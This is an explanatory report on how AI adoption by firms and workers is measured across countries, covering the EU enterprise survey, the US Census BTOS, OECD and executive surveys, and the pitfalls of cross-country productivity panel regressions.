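# Measuring AI adoption across countries: the indicators and what cross-country panel studies can show

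## What counts as AI adoption, and what a cross-country panel compares

AI adoption means the use of artificial intelligence by firms, workers or the public, and an adoption rate is the share of them that use it at all. Statistical offices, central banks and universities publish such rates. To study whether places that take up AI faster also become more productive, economists often use a cross-country panel, which follows the same countries, industries or firms over several periods.

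Adoption rates vary widely, even for one country. In the first quarter of 2025, 7% of US firms used AI according to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks. In November 2025, when the survey used a broader question, the rate was 17%. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI use in Europe and the US, projected a rate of about 34% for early 2025 from European data. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports 78% from a November 2025 survey of senior executives. Growth over the year explains little of the difference, since the BTOS rate was still only just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

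Earlier US estimates also varied widely. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, found adoption rates from 5% to about 40% in surveys of firms and from 20% to 40% in surveys of workers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, which includes the executive survey, report that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

### The choices behind an adoption figure

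An adopter can be a firm, a worker, a private person or a user account. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20.2% of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, while 41.1% of employed people used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code). Use by firms and use by workers overlap only in part, because an employer may run fraud-detection software that almost no employee touches, and employees may use a chatbot that their employer never bought. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms use AI in a business function and that 23% have workers who use it for their own tasks. Some firms are in one group but not the other.

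Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that even the firm is too coarse a unit, because one firm may have a purchased assistant, an in-house model and several other applications at once. In his example, the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and applied it to its own archive of past system migrations. KPMG trained no new model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant, but the archive makes the result hard to copy, so it is unclear whether this is adoption or innovation. Of the 44 firm-level studies he reviewed, 35 examine adoption and 9 examine invention, and authors often use "adopting", "investing in" and "innovating with" AI interchangeably. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, similarly argues that datasets on AI invention and AI use measure different things and can lead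 to different conclusions.

Every adoption rate also needs a denominator, the whole group that adopters are a share of. The BTOS covers nonfarm businesses with employees and at least $1,000 in receipts. The main European source, Eurostat's yearly survey of ICT use in firms (the EU enterprise survey from here on), covers only firms with at least 10 employees and leaves out agriculture, mining and public services. By Allen's count, about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so the European denominator would exclude most US firms. Some data have no usable denominator. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) breaks down active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for organisations, by job title. The researchers could not turn the shares of users into adoption rates because they could not see how many employees each firm has in each role.

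Adoption rates also depend on which technologies a survey counts. Among the US executives, the rate is 78% for AI of any kind and 54% for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The EU enterprise survey names eight technologies and counts a firm as an adopter if it uses at least one. Eurostat added the eighth, generating pictures, video and sound, in 2025, so a firm that used only an image generator was a non-adopter in 2024 and an adopter in 2025. Surveys also miss AI use that respondents do not notice. EIG (2026), a US research group, points out that software often has AI built into it, and that workers who use such software may not know they are using AI.

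Measured adoption depends heavily on which purposes a survey counts. Any-purpose use covers AI in any business function, including marketing and accounting, while use in production covers only the making of a firm's goods or services. Bick and colleagues found that any-purpose use is on average five times as common as use in production among European firms. The US rate rose from about 10% to 17% when the Census Bureau moved from the narrow wording to the broad one. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes this increase to the change in the question, not to a sudden surge in use.

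Surveys also use different reference periods, which can greatly affect the measured adoption rate. The BTOS question covers the last two weeks, the EU enterprise survey covers current use, and Eurostat's household survey covers the last three months. In an Italian household survey from April 2024, cited by Bick and colleagues, 36.7% of respondents had used AI in the previous twelve months, but only 20.1% had used it in the previous month.

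A yes-or-no question about AI use leaves respondents to decide how much use counts. Allen reports that in November 2025, 40.7% of US workers used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. Economists distinguish the adoption rate from the intensity of use, which is how much adopters use AI. The share of all working hours that workers spend using AI, with non-users counted as zero, combines the two. In a US survey from early 2026, that share was 5.2%, and 43% of workers were adopters.

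### Counting firms or counting employees

The remaining choice is weighting, and a small invented economy makes it plain. It has 100 firms and 950 workers.

| | Firms | Workers per firm | Workers in total | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 5 | 95 | 475 | 5 |
| Small firms | 95 | 5 | 475 | 0 |

If five of 100 firms use AI, the firm-weighted adoption rate is 5%. If those five firms employ 475 of the 950 workers, the employment-weighted rate is 50%. The employment-weighted rate counts every worker whose employer uses AI, including those who don't use it themselves. If one in five workers at those five firms uses AI, and nobody at the other firms does, the worker adoption rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%.

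Suppose a second country has the same numbers of small and large firms, but 20 of the small ones use AI and none of the large ones do. Its firm-weighted adoption rate is 20%, four times the first country's, but its employment-weighted rate is about 10.5%, far below the first country's.

Employment in real economies is also concentrated in a few large firms. Allen shows that US firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but 56.2% of employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of US firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Weighting explains just part of the gap between the surveys, since the executives' figure falls only from 78% to 69% without weights.

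The choice of measure can also change how industries rank. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares two measures of AI use by US sector, both from a Census Bureau survey covering 2017. The share of firms using AI correlates at 0.89 with the sector's BTOS adoption rate in 2025–26. The share of employment in AI-using firms correlates at only 0.32, because it depends on a few large firms in retail, transportation and manufacturing. For a study that compares industries, a change in ranking is a more serious problem than a difference in the overall level.

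### The basic panel regression

Suppose a researcher has two numbers for each country *c*, industry *i* and year *t*: productivity growth *g* and the adoption rate *A*. The basic panel regression is

$$g_{cit} = \beta A_{cit} + \alpha_c + \gamma_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{cit}$$

The researcher wants to estimate the coefficient β. If β is 0.1, an adoption rate 10 percentage points higher goes with productivity growth about 1 percentage point a year faster. The last term, ε, holds everything else that affects growth.

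Productivity here can mean labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, or total factor productivity, which is output that measured labour and capital do not account for. If output grows by 4% in a year, hours by 1% and capital by 3%, labour productivity grows by about 3%. If labour receives two thirds of income and capital one third, labour contributes about 0.7 points of the output growth and capital 1 point, which leaves about 2.3% for total factor productivity. A firm that buys servers to run AI may therefore raise its labour productivity without raising its total factor productivity, if the statistics record the servers as capital.

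The terms α, γ and δ are fixed effects, meaning a separate constant for each country, each industry and each year. The country constant removes whatever makes all of a country's industries grow faster or slower throughout the period, such as catching up with richer neighbours. The industry constant removes growth differences between industries that hold across countries, such as software's tendency to grow faster than hotels. The year constant removes shocks that hit all countries and industries alike, as the pandemic partly did. None of the three removes a shock to one country in one year. Removing that requires a constant for each pair of country and year, which limits the comparison to industries in the same country and year.

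The regression uses only the part of adoption that country, industry and year do not predict. The OECD's figures for 2025 give a rough illustration. Across the OECD, 57.3% of ICT firms used AI, about 37 points more than firms in general. Sweden's overall rate was over 35%, at least 15 points above the OECD average. Adding both gaps to the OECD average predicts a rate of 72% or slightly more for Swedish ICT firms, but the actual rate was 87.9%. The regression uses the remaining 16 points or so, and similar differences elsewhere, to test whether industries with higher adoption than predicted, such as Swedish ICT, also had higher productivity growth than predicted.

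The country constants are meant to discard a lot of information. Adoption differences between countries persist. In the data of Bick and colleagues, the rank correlation of European countries' adoption rates between any two survey years from 2021 to 2025 is above 0.8. The constants absorb the lasting part of these differences, along with any benefit of AI that reaches all industries in a country equally. β therefore estimates relative gains between industries and may be well below or above the effect on the whole economy.

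Researchers often replace yearly growth with a long difference, a regression on changes over several years, for example from 2019 to 2024. This gives slow benefits time to appear and reduces the influence of a single unusual year, but it also shrinks the sample. Each industry in each country contributes only one observation, so 29 countries with ten industries each give at most 290.

A regression produces a β whether or not adoption affects productivity. Interpreting β as the effect of adoption requires identification, the set of assumptions that justify that interpretation. The main assumption in the equation above is that, once the constants are included, nothing in ε moves together with adoption. Suppose one government paid for new computer systems in its banks. Those banks might adopt more AI and also grow faster for reasons unrelated to AI, and a researcher who read β as the effect of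 adoption would attribute the whole gain to AI. An instrument, a variable that affects productivity only by shifting adoption, would solve the problem, but good ones are hard to find.

### Three threats to a causal reading

Richer countries and better-managed firms adopt AI first. More than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI in 2025, against less than 10% in Bulgaria, Poland and Romania, and adoption in Europe generally rises with income per head. Management quality is just as closely related to adoption. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between countries' management scores and their firms' AI use, though for only eight countries. Within the UK in 2023, 2% of firms in the lowest tenth by management score used AI, compared with 20% in the highest tenth. Well-managed firms would probably have grown faster even without AI, and country constants account for this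 only where good management is spread evenly across a country's industries. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish* (2026) also notes that generative AI has no untreated control group, so researchers can compare heavier with lighter exposure but not exposure with none.

Adoption is also measured with error, and the choices described above determine what kind. An error of the same proportion in every country is fairly harmless, because a researcher who knows its size can correct for it. If every country's rate were a fifth of its true value, for example, β would come out five times too large. Errors that differ between countries are worse. When Eurostat added image and video generation to its list in 2025, the year constant could absorb the average rise but not the extra rise in countries where such tools were popular. The new BTOS wording affected only the US, so a year constant shared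 with Europe cannot remove the jump it caused. Purely random errors tend to shrink β towards zero, an effect called attenuation.

Finally, the period of wide use is short. In the EU, about 8% of firms used AI in 2021 and 2023, 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The European productivity data that Bick and colleagues could match to these rates end in 2024, so a long difference that starts in 2019 mostly covers years in which few firms used AI. Gains may also come late. Among listed US firms, the productivity gains that go with AI investment build up over several years, according to the University of Maryland's *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*. A β near zero in current data is therefore weak evidence that AI will not raise productivity. A large β is also suspect, because it would attribute several years of faster growth to a technology that most adopters had only just started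 to use.

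## Official business surveys

Two official surveys, the EU enterprise survey and the BTOS, have measured firms' use of AI repeatedly over several years. Researchers who need adoption rates for a panel usually start with one of them.

### The EU enterprise survey

Eurostat writes a model questionnaire, which national statistical offices use to survey firms in the first quarter of each year. In 2025 they surveyed 157,000 firms. A "2025" adoption rate therefore describes early 2025, although Eurostat released it on 11 December 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). On the same timetable, the EU averages for 2026 should appear in December 2026.

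Under Eurostat's instructions, which Bick and colleagues reproduce, the respondent should be a decision maker with major responsibility for information technology. In a larger firm, that is the head of the IT department or a senior colleague, and in a smaller one, the managing director or the owner. Someone who deals only with accounting does not qualify. Such a decision maker should know what software the firm has bought, but perhaps not how employees use chatbots on their own initiative.

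Eurostat's published totals leave out banks, insurers, schools and hospitals, as well as agriculture, mining and public services. EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*, a reprint of Eurostat's release on the 2024 round, lists the industries covered, which include manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, information and communication, real estate, and professional and administrative services. In the US, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI in spring 2026, against 19.8% of all firms, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Leaving out finance therefore probably lowers the EU rate a little.

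The survey covers all 27 EU members, Norway, Iceland and several countries that have applied to join the EU. Eurostat publishes the share of firms that use AI by country, industry and size class, counting each firm equally regardless of how many people it employs. Researchers who want a complete panel can use far fewer countries. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, combined the survey with data on skills, regulation and the age of the workforce, and their main panel covers 15 EU countries and 24 industries for 2021–25. When they dropped the survey's questions on obstacles to adoption, they could use 17 countries.

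Eurostat added the AI questions in 2021, left them out in 2022 and has asked them every year since 2023. Firms see a list of technologies and tick all that they use. The 2025 list had eight items:

- analysis of written language (text mining)
- conversion of speech into a machine-readable format
- generation of written language, speech or programming code
- identification of objects or people in images
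- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows, or help with decisions
- physical movement of machines, such as autonomous robots and drones
- generation of pictures, video or sound (new in 2025)

With a list, respondents do not have to decide for themselves what AI means.

Firms that tick at least one item then report which of seven business functions use AI: marketing or sales, production or service processes, administration and management, logistics, IT security, accounting and finance, and research and development. For production, the questionnaire gives examples such as predicting when machines need maintenance or spotting defective products with cameras. A firm that uses AI only to draft letters is unlikely to count that as production, which helps to explain why AI use for any purpose is so much more common than use in production.

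The EU-wide adoption rate was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. Eurostat revises these figures slightly. For example, its release on the 2024 round gave 8.0% for 2023. In 2025 Denmark had the highest rate in the EU and Romania the lowest, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The table shows both countries, with Bulgaria for comparison. The 2023 rates for Denmark and Romania are the 2024 rates minus the rise Eurostat reported for that year.

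| Share of firms using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15.2% | 27.6% | 42.0% |
| EU | 8.1% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Bulgaria | 3.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Romania | 1.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

Whether Denmark or Romania adopted AI faster depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or proportionally. Denmark's rate rose almost 27 percentage points in two years, to about 2.8 times its starting level. Romania's rose fewer than 4 points but more than tripled. Denmark therefore ranks as the faster adopter in a regression on percentage points, and Romania does in a regression on logarithms, which measure proportional change. The spread between countries has widened in percentage points. Bick and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of country rates doubled from 4.9 points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025.

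### How the eighth technology breaks the series

Adding an eighth item to the list can only raise the adoption rate, and the resulting break in the series equals the share of firms that ticked only that item. Eurostat publishes a rate for each item, but firms can tick several items, so these rates give only a range for the size of the break.

Cyprus Mail reports that 9.5% of EU firms used AI to generate pictures, video or sound in 2025, a use that was not on the survey's earlier list of technologies. If all of these firms also used another listed technology, the new item did not affect the overall rate, and the full rise of 6.5 points from 13.5% in 2024 is comparable with earlier years. If none of them did, the rate under the old list would have been 10.5%, lower than in 2024.

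German data suggest that the break is well below its upper limit. In 2025, 26% of German firms used at least one technology, and the rates for the eight items add up to about 67%. The average adopter therefore ticked two or three items, and many users of image generators probably had text tools as well. The EU rate was also already growing strongly before the list changed, rising by more than 5 percentage points between 2023 and 2024.

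Dropping the eighth item would probably not give an accurate measure of growth, even if the data allowed it. Bick and colleagues point out that image and sound generation improved greatly between early 2024 and early 2025. Some firms that ticked only this item were probably new users whom the old list would have missed, so the seven-item rate would probably understate growth. The published rate overstates growth because it counts earlier users for the first time.

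Cette and colleagues avoid the problem in their panel by combining the separate rates for the seven original items into a principal component, a weighted average that keeps as much of the variation between countries and industries as one number can. Researchers without access to firm-level answers can do this too, since Eurostat publishes each item separately. The result is an index rather than a share of firms, so its regression coefficient is harder to interpret.

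The third of the seven items may also have changed. Eurostat's notes on the 2024 round describe it as generating written or spoken language, while the 2025 wording adds programming code. If the notes reflect the full 2024 questionnaire, some software firms may have been newly counted as adopters in 2025 without changing what they do.

Eurostat also marks a break in the series in 2023 for France and Sweden, so a long difference that starts in 2021 mixes the change in AI use in both countries with a change in measurement.

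### The BTOS

The Census Bureau splits the BTOS sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm employers into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys a different panel every two weeks and returns to each one after twelve weeks, so consecutive readings come from different firms.

The survey's main advantage is speed, and the Census Bureau skips some checks to achieve it. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, staff do not edit the answers, and they correct for firms that fail to respond by adjusting the weights of those that do.

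The AI question, introduced in September 2023, originally asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Its examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition, and firms could answer yes, no or do not know. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI use in "any of its business functions" and kept the examples.

The Bureau reworded the question again for the collection that began on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new text, which asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that the earlier name was AI. The examples now include generative tools for marketing and coding, virtual agents for customer service, and forecasting.

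The table shows the rate under each wording. The first figure comes from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the early 2024 and September 2025 figures from Goldschlag, an economist at EIG, and the first-quarter 2025 figure from Bick and colleagues. The later figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, where the US consultancy Kent Applied republishes the Census series.

| Period | Wording | US firms using AI |
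|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Producing goods or services | 7.0% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| 3–16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| 20 April–3 May 2026 | Any business function | 19.5% |
| 21 September–4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
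| 5–18 October 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 24.2% |
| 19 October–1 November 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

A federal shutdown interrupted the survey in the autumn of 2025, leaving a gap between the last reading under the old question and the first under the new one. The rate probably grew little in that time. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), it had risen by 3.9 points in the year before the change, and two months at that pace would add less than one of the 7 points between the two readings.

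The effect of the second rewording is much smaller and harder to see. The rate had been rising by about half a point per reading since August 2026. It then fell by 0.4 points and recovered to 25.0%, less than a point below that trend. Dips at least that large also occurred under the old wording, such as the drop from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026.

Some firms nevertheless seem to have found the new term confusing. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "do not know" rose after the change. Those firms count as non-users in the published adoption rate. Just before the rewording, 27.6% of health care businesses answered yes and 63.0% answered no, which leaves about 9% who gave neither answer. Excluding these businesses would raise the sector's rate to about 30%.

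Single readings are noisy, especially for groups of firms. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo published a chart in which AI use by firms with at least 250 employees seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. When Willison redrew it a year later with the new question, the rate for firms of that size had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. Researchers who want yearly values for a panel should average at least six consecutive readings, so that every firm in the sample has had one chance to answer. Averaged this way, the US rate rose from 17.9% in the twelve weeks ending in late January 2026 to 23.3% in the twelve weeks ending in early October.

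In its own articles, the Census Bureau dates a reading by the day collection ended. Kent Applied dates the same reading by the end of the period that firms were asked to describe, which is two weeks earlier. The Bureau's 19.8% for 3 May 2026 is therefore Kent Applied's figure for 19 April.

The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and their answers have been fairly accurate for the whole economy. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI, and the Federal Reserve found that actual use was in line with that by the end of June. Over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the June 2026 readings were 20.6% and 21.7%.

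### Comparing production use in the US and the EU

Until November 2025, the only measure both surveys shared was AI use in production. In the first quarter of 2025, the rate was 7% in the US and 4% in the EU. Among the European countries, only Sweden (9%) and Austria had higher rates than the US, and Serbia's was below 1%.

The two figures are not strictly comparable. The very small firms in the BTOS raise the US rate rather than lower it. US firms with one to four employees used AI in production more often than average in early 2025, and when Bick and colleagues restricted the US data to firms with at least 10 employees, the rate fell from 7.0% to 6.3%.

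Other differences probably lower the US figure relative to Europe's. A manufacturer that runs an AI inspection tool once a month might truthfully report current use to Eurostat and no use in the last two weeks to the Census Bureau. European firms also see a list of technologies before the question on production, which may remind them of something they use. The Census Bureau does not ask for an IT specialist, and most of its other questions concern revenue, employment and business conditions, so the person who answers is probably a general manager.

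The US therefore probably does lead in production use, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Some of the available corrections would widen it and others would narrow it, and only the correction for firm size has been quantified.

### Projecting any-purpose use in the US

The BTOS had no figure for any-purpose use before November 2025, so Bick and colleagues estimated one from European data. Across European countries, the rate of AI use in production and the rate of use for any purpose correlate at 0.86. They fitted a line to these rates, which predicts an any-purpose rate of 34% at the US production rate of 7.0%, about the same as in the Netherlands.

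Multiplying 7% by the European ratio of about five to one gives nearly the same answer, 35%.

An error in the production rate grows about fivefold or more in the projection. Using the 6.3% rate for firms with at least 10 employees lowers the input by 0.7 points and the projected rate from 34% to 30%. A change in question wording can easily shift the production rate by that much. The US rate is also near the top of the European range, where there are few countries to fit the line.

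The method assumes that US firms spread AI across business functions as European firms do, which later US data make doubtful. By September 2025 the US production rate had reached 10%. Multiplying it by the European ratio of five gives an any-purpose rate of 50%, higher than Denmark's. Two months later, the Census Bureau measured 17.3% with the broader question, less than twice the production rate.

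This could be because the new BTOS question misses many adopters. Alternatively, US firms may already have been reporting uses like marketing and customer service under "producing goods or services", which would make both the 7% starting point and the projection too high. Bick and colleagues take the first view. They note that the expert feedback and testing behind the Census Bureau's change are consistent with firms having read the old question narrowly.

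### Why the broader question still gave 17%

Firm size explains little of the gap between 34% and 17%. Restricting the November 2025 figure to firms with at least 10 employees raises it only from 17.3% to 19.4%. The gap also persists among large firms, which both surveys cover. Across the OECD, 52.0% of large firms used AI in 2025, while the US rate for firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7% in autumn 2026.

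The form of the question probably matters more. Between December 2023 and February 2024, the Census Bureau ran a supplement to the BTOS that listed 18 AI technologies, from chatbots to machine vision, and asked businesses which of them they used in producing goods or services. The adoption rate was 8.8%, compared with 5.0% on the standard question at the same time. If a list raised the newer question's 17.3% by the same proportion, the rate would be about 30%, as high as the projection for firms with at least 10 employees. But some of the gap between 8.8% and 5.0% must come from the supplement's longer reference period, the last six months.

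A second supplement, between December 2025 and February 2026, asked about AI use over six months, as the first had, but listed 15 business functions, from legal work to human resources, instead of technologies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on this supplement, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, about the same rate as the ordinary question gave. Listing functions therefore seems to have done little to help respondents remember AI use, and naming technologies may be what raises the rate. The evidence is weak because the two supplements ran two years apart and the public became much more familiar with AI in between.

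Less informed respondents may account for part of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that the people who fill in the BTOS know less about AI use across their firm than senior executives do. That would also be consistent with some firms answering "do not know".

The BTOS rate is best treated as a lower bound on any-purpose use. Comparing it directly with the EU series would imply that US firms reached the EU's early-2025 rate of 20% only in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the US lead in production use. The 34% is a rough estimate of what a European-style survey of US firms would find, and a panel that uses it as a US data point would be using European data twice.

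### The OECD database and other national surveys

The OECD gathers the results of national surveys into one database. Its average AI adoption rate was 8.7% in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. These averages cover only member countries "where data are available", so the group is incomplete and changes over time. The EU's rates for the same years were similar, at 8.1%, 13.5% and 20.0%, as expected, since 22 of the 38 OECD members belong to the EU and supply results from the same questionnaire. The OECD average therefore largely reflects the EU enterprise survey, and agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

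The database is more useful for its breakdowns by firm size and industry. In 2025, the adoption rate among small firms was 17.4%, about a third of the rate among large firms. Adoption also grew quickly in industries that had lagged, rising by 62.5% in a year in accommodation and food services and by 59.1% in construction. These are proportional increases from a low base, as in Romania.

Outside the EU, each statistical office sets its own rules. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics asked about AI in its Management and Expectations Survey in November and December 2023. The sample covers private firms with at least 10 employees and leaves out agriculture and finance, much like the European one. But the office asked firms a general question about whether they use AI and did not show them Eurostat's list. It also asks about AI in its more frequent Business Insights and Conditions Survey,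 which includes smaller firms.

Canada's statistical office asks about AI in its quarterly Canadian Survey on Business Conditions. Like the old US question, the Canadian one refers to producing goods or delivering services, but it covers the previous twelve months instead of two weeks. The Canadian survey and Australia's Business Characteristics Survey include employers of any size. Korea's Survey of Business Activities covers firms with at least 50 employees, and the Japanese communications ministry's survey covers firms with at least 100. Since large firms adopt AI much more often than small ones, the Korean and Japanese rates would be higher than the European ones even if firms of the same size adopted AI at the same rate. Researchers can compare these countries only within size classes that the surveys share.

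Coverage of poorer countries is patchy. The EU enterprise survey includes some candidate countries, and Eurostat's 2026 report on AI has results for part of the Western Balkans, according to the Western Balkans Info Hub's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union*. In Turkey, another candidate, fewer than 10% of firms used AI in 2025. Brazil's Cetic.br, a research centre for internet statistics, surveys firms with at least 10 employees, following international guidelines close to Eurostat's. Low-income countries have very little survey data of this kind, so studies that aim for worldwide coverage mostly rely on usage records and web traffic.

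The last table shows what the main official sources offer for a panel study. Starting years and breaks in the data are the main limits, since only the EU enterprise survey covers several countries and has more than three years between its first and last readings.

| Source | Countries | Years with AI data | Smallest firm | Question | Known breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU enterprise survey | 27 EU members, Norway, Iceland and some candidate countries | 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 | 10 employees | Current use of any listed technology | 2023 in France and Sweden; eighth technology in 2025 |
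| BTOS | US | Every two weeks since September 2023 | 1 employee | Use in the last two weeks, in production and later in any business function | Wider question in November 2025; "Super Intelligence" wording in October 2026 |
| UK Management and Expectations Survey | UK | 2023 | 10 employees | General question on AI use | None, with a single round |
| OECD database | OECD members with data | Averages for 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Depends on the national survey | Depends on the national survey | Those of the national surveys |

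## Surveys of executives, workers and households

Official business surveys found that about a fifth of firms used AI in the EU in early 2025 and in the US a year later. Central banks that surveyed senior executives around the end of 2025 found a rate of about 70%. Surveys of workers and households ask people about their own use, and most of their rates fall between those two figures.

### What executives report

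Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in four standing panels. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the US panel, the Bank of England the UK one, the Bundesbank the German one and Macquarie University the Australian one. The AI adoption rate was 78% in the US, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The 69% average weights each country by its number of responses, so it describes the pooled sample rather than the four economies together.

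Executives ticked the technologies their firm uses from a short list. The most common was text generation with large language models, at 41% of firms. About 30% used machine learning to process data, and about as many created visual content with AI. Robotics (9%) and autonomous vehicles (3%) were rare.

Respondents in the US and UK panels are unpaid, and staff recruit them by telephone to confirm who they are. Yotzov and colleagues regard this as an advantage because earlier research found that up to 80% of participants in paid online surveys of rare groups can be impostors. They also show that sales and employment growth in the panels have tracked national statistics for about a decade, once the panel series are adjusted to have the same mean and variance as the official ones. The match shows that the panels pick up booms and slumps at the right time, but it cannot show whether firms that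 use AI are more likely to join.

The executives use AI fairly little themselves. In a typical week 28% don't use it at all, 41% use it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five hours. The average is about 1.5 hours a week, calculated by assigning a number of hours to each answer.

Asked about the past three years, 89% of executives reported that AI had no impact on sales per employee, the survey's measure of productivity, and more than 90% reported none on employment. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gives an average productivity gain of 0.29% and almost no change in employment. Averaged over only the 69% of firms that use AI, the gain is about 0.4%. The method is too coarse to detect effects much smaller than 2.5%, since an executive who thinks AI raised sales per employee by 0.5% may well choose "no impact".

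The same executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and lowering employment by 0.7% on average, though 60% expect no effect on productivity. US firms expect a productivity gain of 2.3%. About 3,000 US employees asked the same questions expect a smaller productivity gain of 0.9% and a 0.5% rise in employment.

### Why Germany's rate is 65% in one survey and 26% in another

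The German panel allows the most direct comparison with official data, because its question closely resembles the one in the EU enterprise survey. Bick and colleagues matched the technologies that appear in both questions.

| Share of German firms using AI for | EU enterprise survey, early 2025 | Bundesbank panel, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed purpose | 26% | 65% |
| Generating text (in the EU survey, also speech and code) | 9% | 46% |
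| Generating pictures or other media | 14% | 30% |
| Machine learning for data analysis | 6% | 21% |
| Recognising objects or people in images | 7% | 15% |
| Robots and autonomous vehicles | 2% | 4% and 3% |

The panel rate is higher in every row, so no single misunderstood item explains the gap of 39 percentage points. Text generation stands out, with a panel rate five times the official rate. Labels may explain part of this difference, since 14% of German firms in the EU survey ticked analysis of written language, and some of them may have been thinking of chatbots.

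Weighting accounts for some of the gap, because the Bundesbank figure is employment-weighted and the EU survey's is not. If removing the weights lowered Germany's rate by nine points, as it does the US rate, Germany's would be about 56%.

Even without weights, the panel figure is not a share of all firms if large firms are over-represented in the sample. About 30% of firms in the US panel have at least 100 employees, compared with roughly 2% of all US firms. In the UK data, a firm ten times as large as another is about seven percentage points more likely to use AI, which gives an idea of how much this could matter. It is less clear that the German panel has this problem, because the Bundesbank draws its sample from the national business register and includes firms with a single employee.

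The two German surveys are also almost a year apart, which affects the comparison. In the UK panel, adoption rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and the turn of the year, so a similar rise in Germany would explain about ten points of the difference between them.

These three corrections add up to about 26 of the 39 points. That estimate is generous, because it relies on US and UK numbers and on the assumption that the German sample is as skewed towards large firms as the corrections imply.

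The order of the questions may explain some of the remainder. The executives reported how often they personally use AI, with Microsoft Copilot as an example, before they answered for the firm. An executive who has reported an hour a week with Copilot may then feel that the firm uses text generation. The gap is widest for text, and the share of executives who use AI themselves (72%) is close to the share of firms that do (69%). Both findings fit this explanation. Bick and colleagues suggest testing it by running the survey without the personal question, which nobody has done yet.

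Yotzov and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the BTOS because their respondents are better informed. This is a weak explanation for the gap with the EU survey in Germany, where that survey already goes to the person in charge of IT. Nearly two thirds of respondents in the UK panel are finance directors, who do not obviously know more than a head of IT about what software the firm runs.

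### The euro-area survey and the bar for counting use

Adoption rates can also be high because even slight use counts as adoption. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, analyses answers from about 6,000 firms in 12 countries to the European Central Bank's survey of firms' access to finance in December 2025. Firms could describe their use as anything from infrequent or experimental to significant. About 70% reported some use, but only 7% called it significant, so the adoption rate depends on how much use the researcher requires.

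The survey also makes firm size a less convincing explanation for the high executive figures. Among firms with fewer than 10 employees, 60% reported some use, compared with 87% of those with at least 250. Because the great majority of firms are very small, a plain count would give a rate close to 60%, so the published 70% must give larger firms more weight. Both figures are far above the 20% that the EU enterprise survey found earlier in the year. A head of IT who ticks technologies that the enterprise "uses" may leave out a few employees' experiments, while a manager who can choose "infrequent" can easily include them.

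Using a lower threshold for counting a firm as an AI user seems to change the ranking of countries as well as the level of adoption. Ireland is among the lowest in the ECB data, with less than 65% of firms using AI, but its rate of 20% in the EU enterprise survey equals the EU average. Finland is near the top in both. With an average of 500 firms per country, the ECB survey has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. It can therefore distinguish the Netherlands, Finland and Austria (all above 80%) from Italy and Ireland, but it cannot reliably rank the countries in between.

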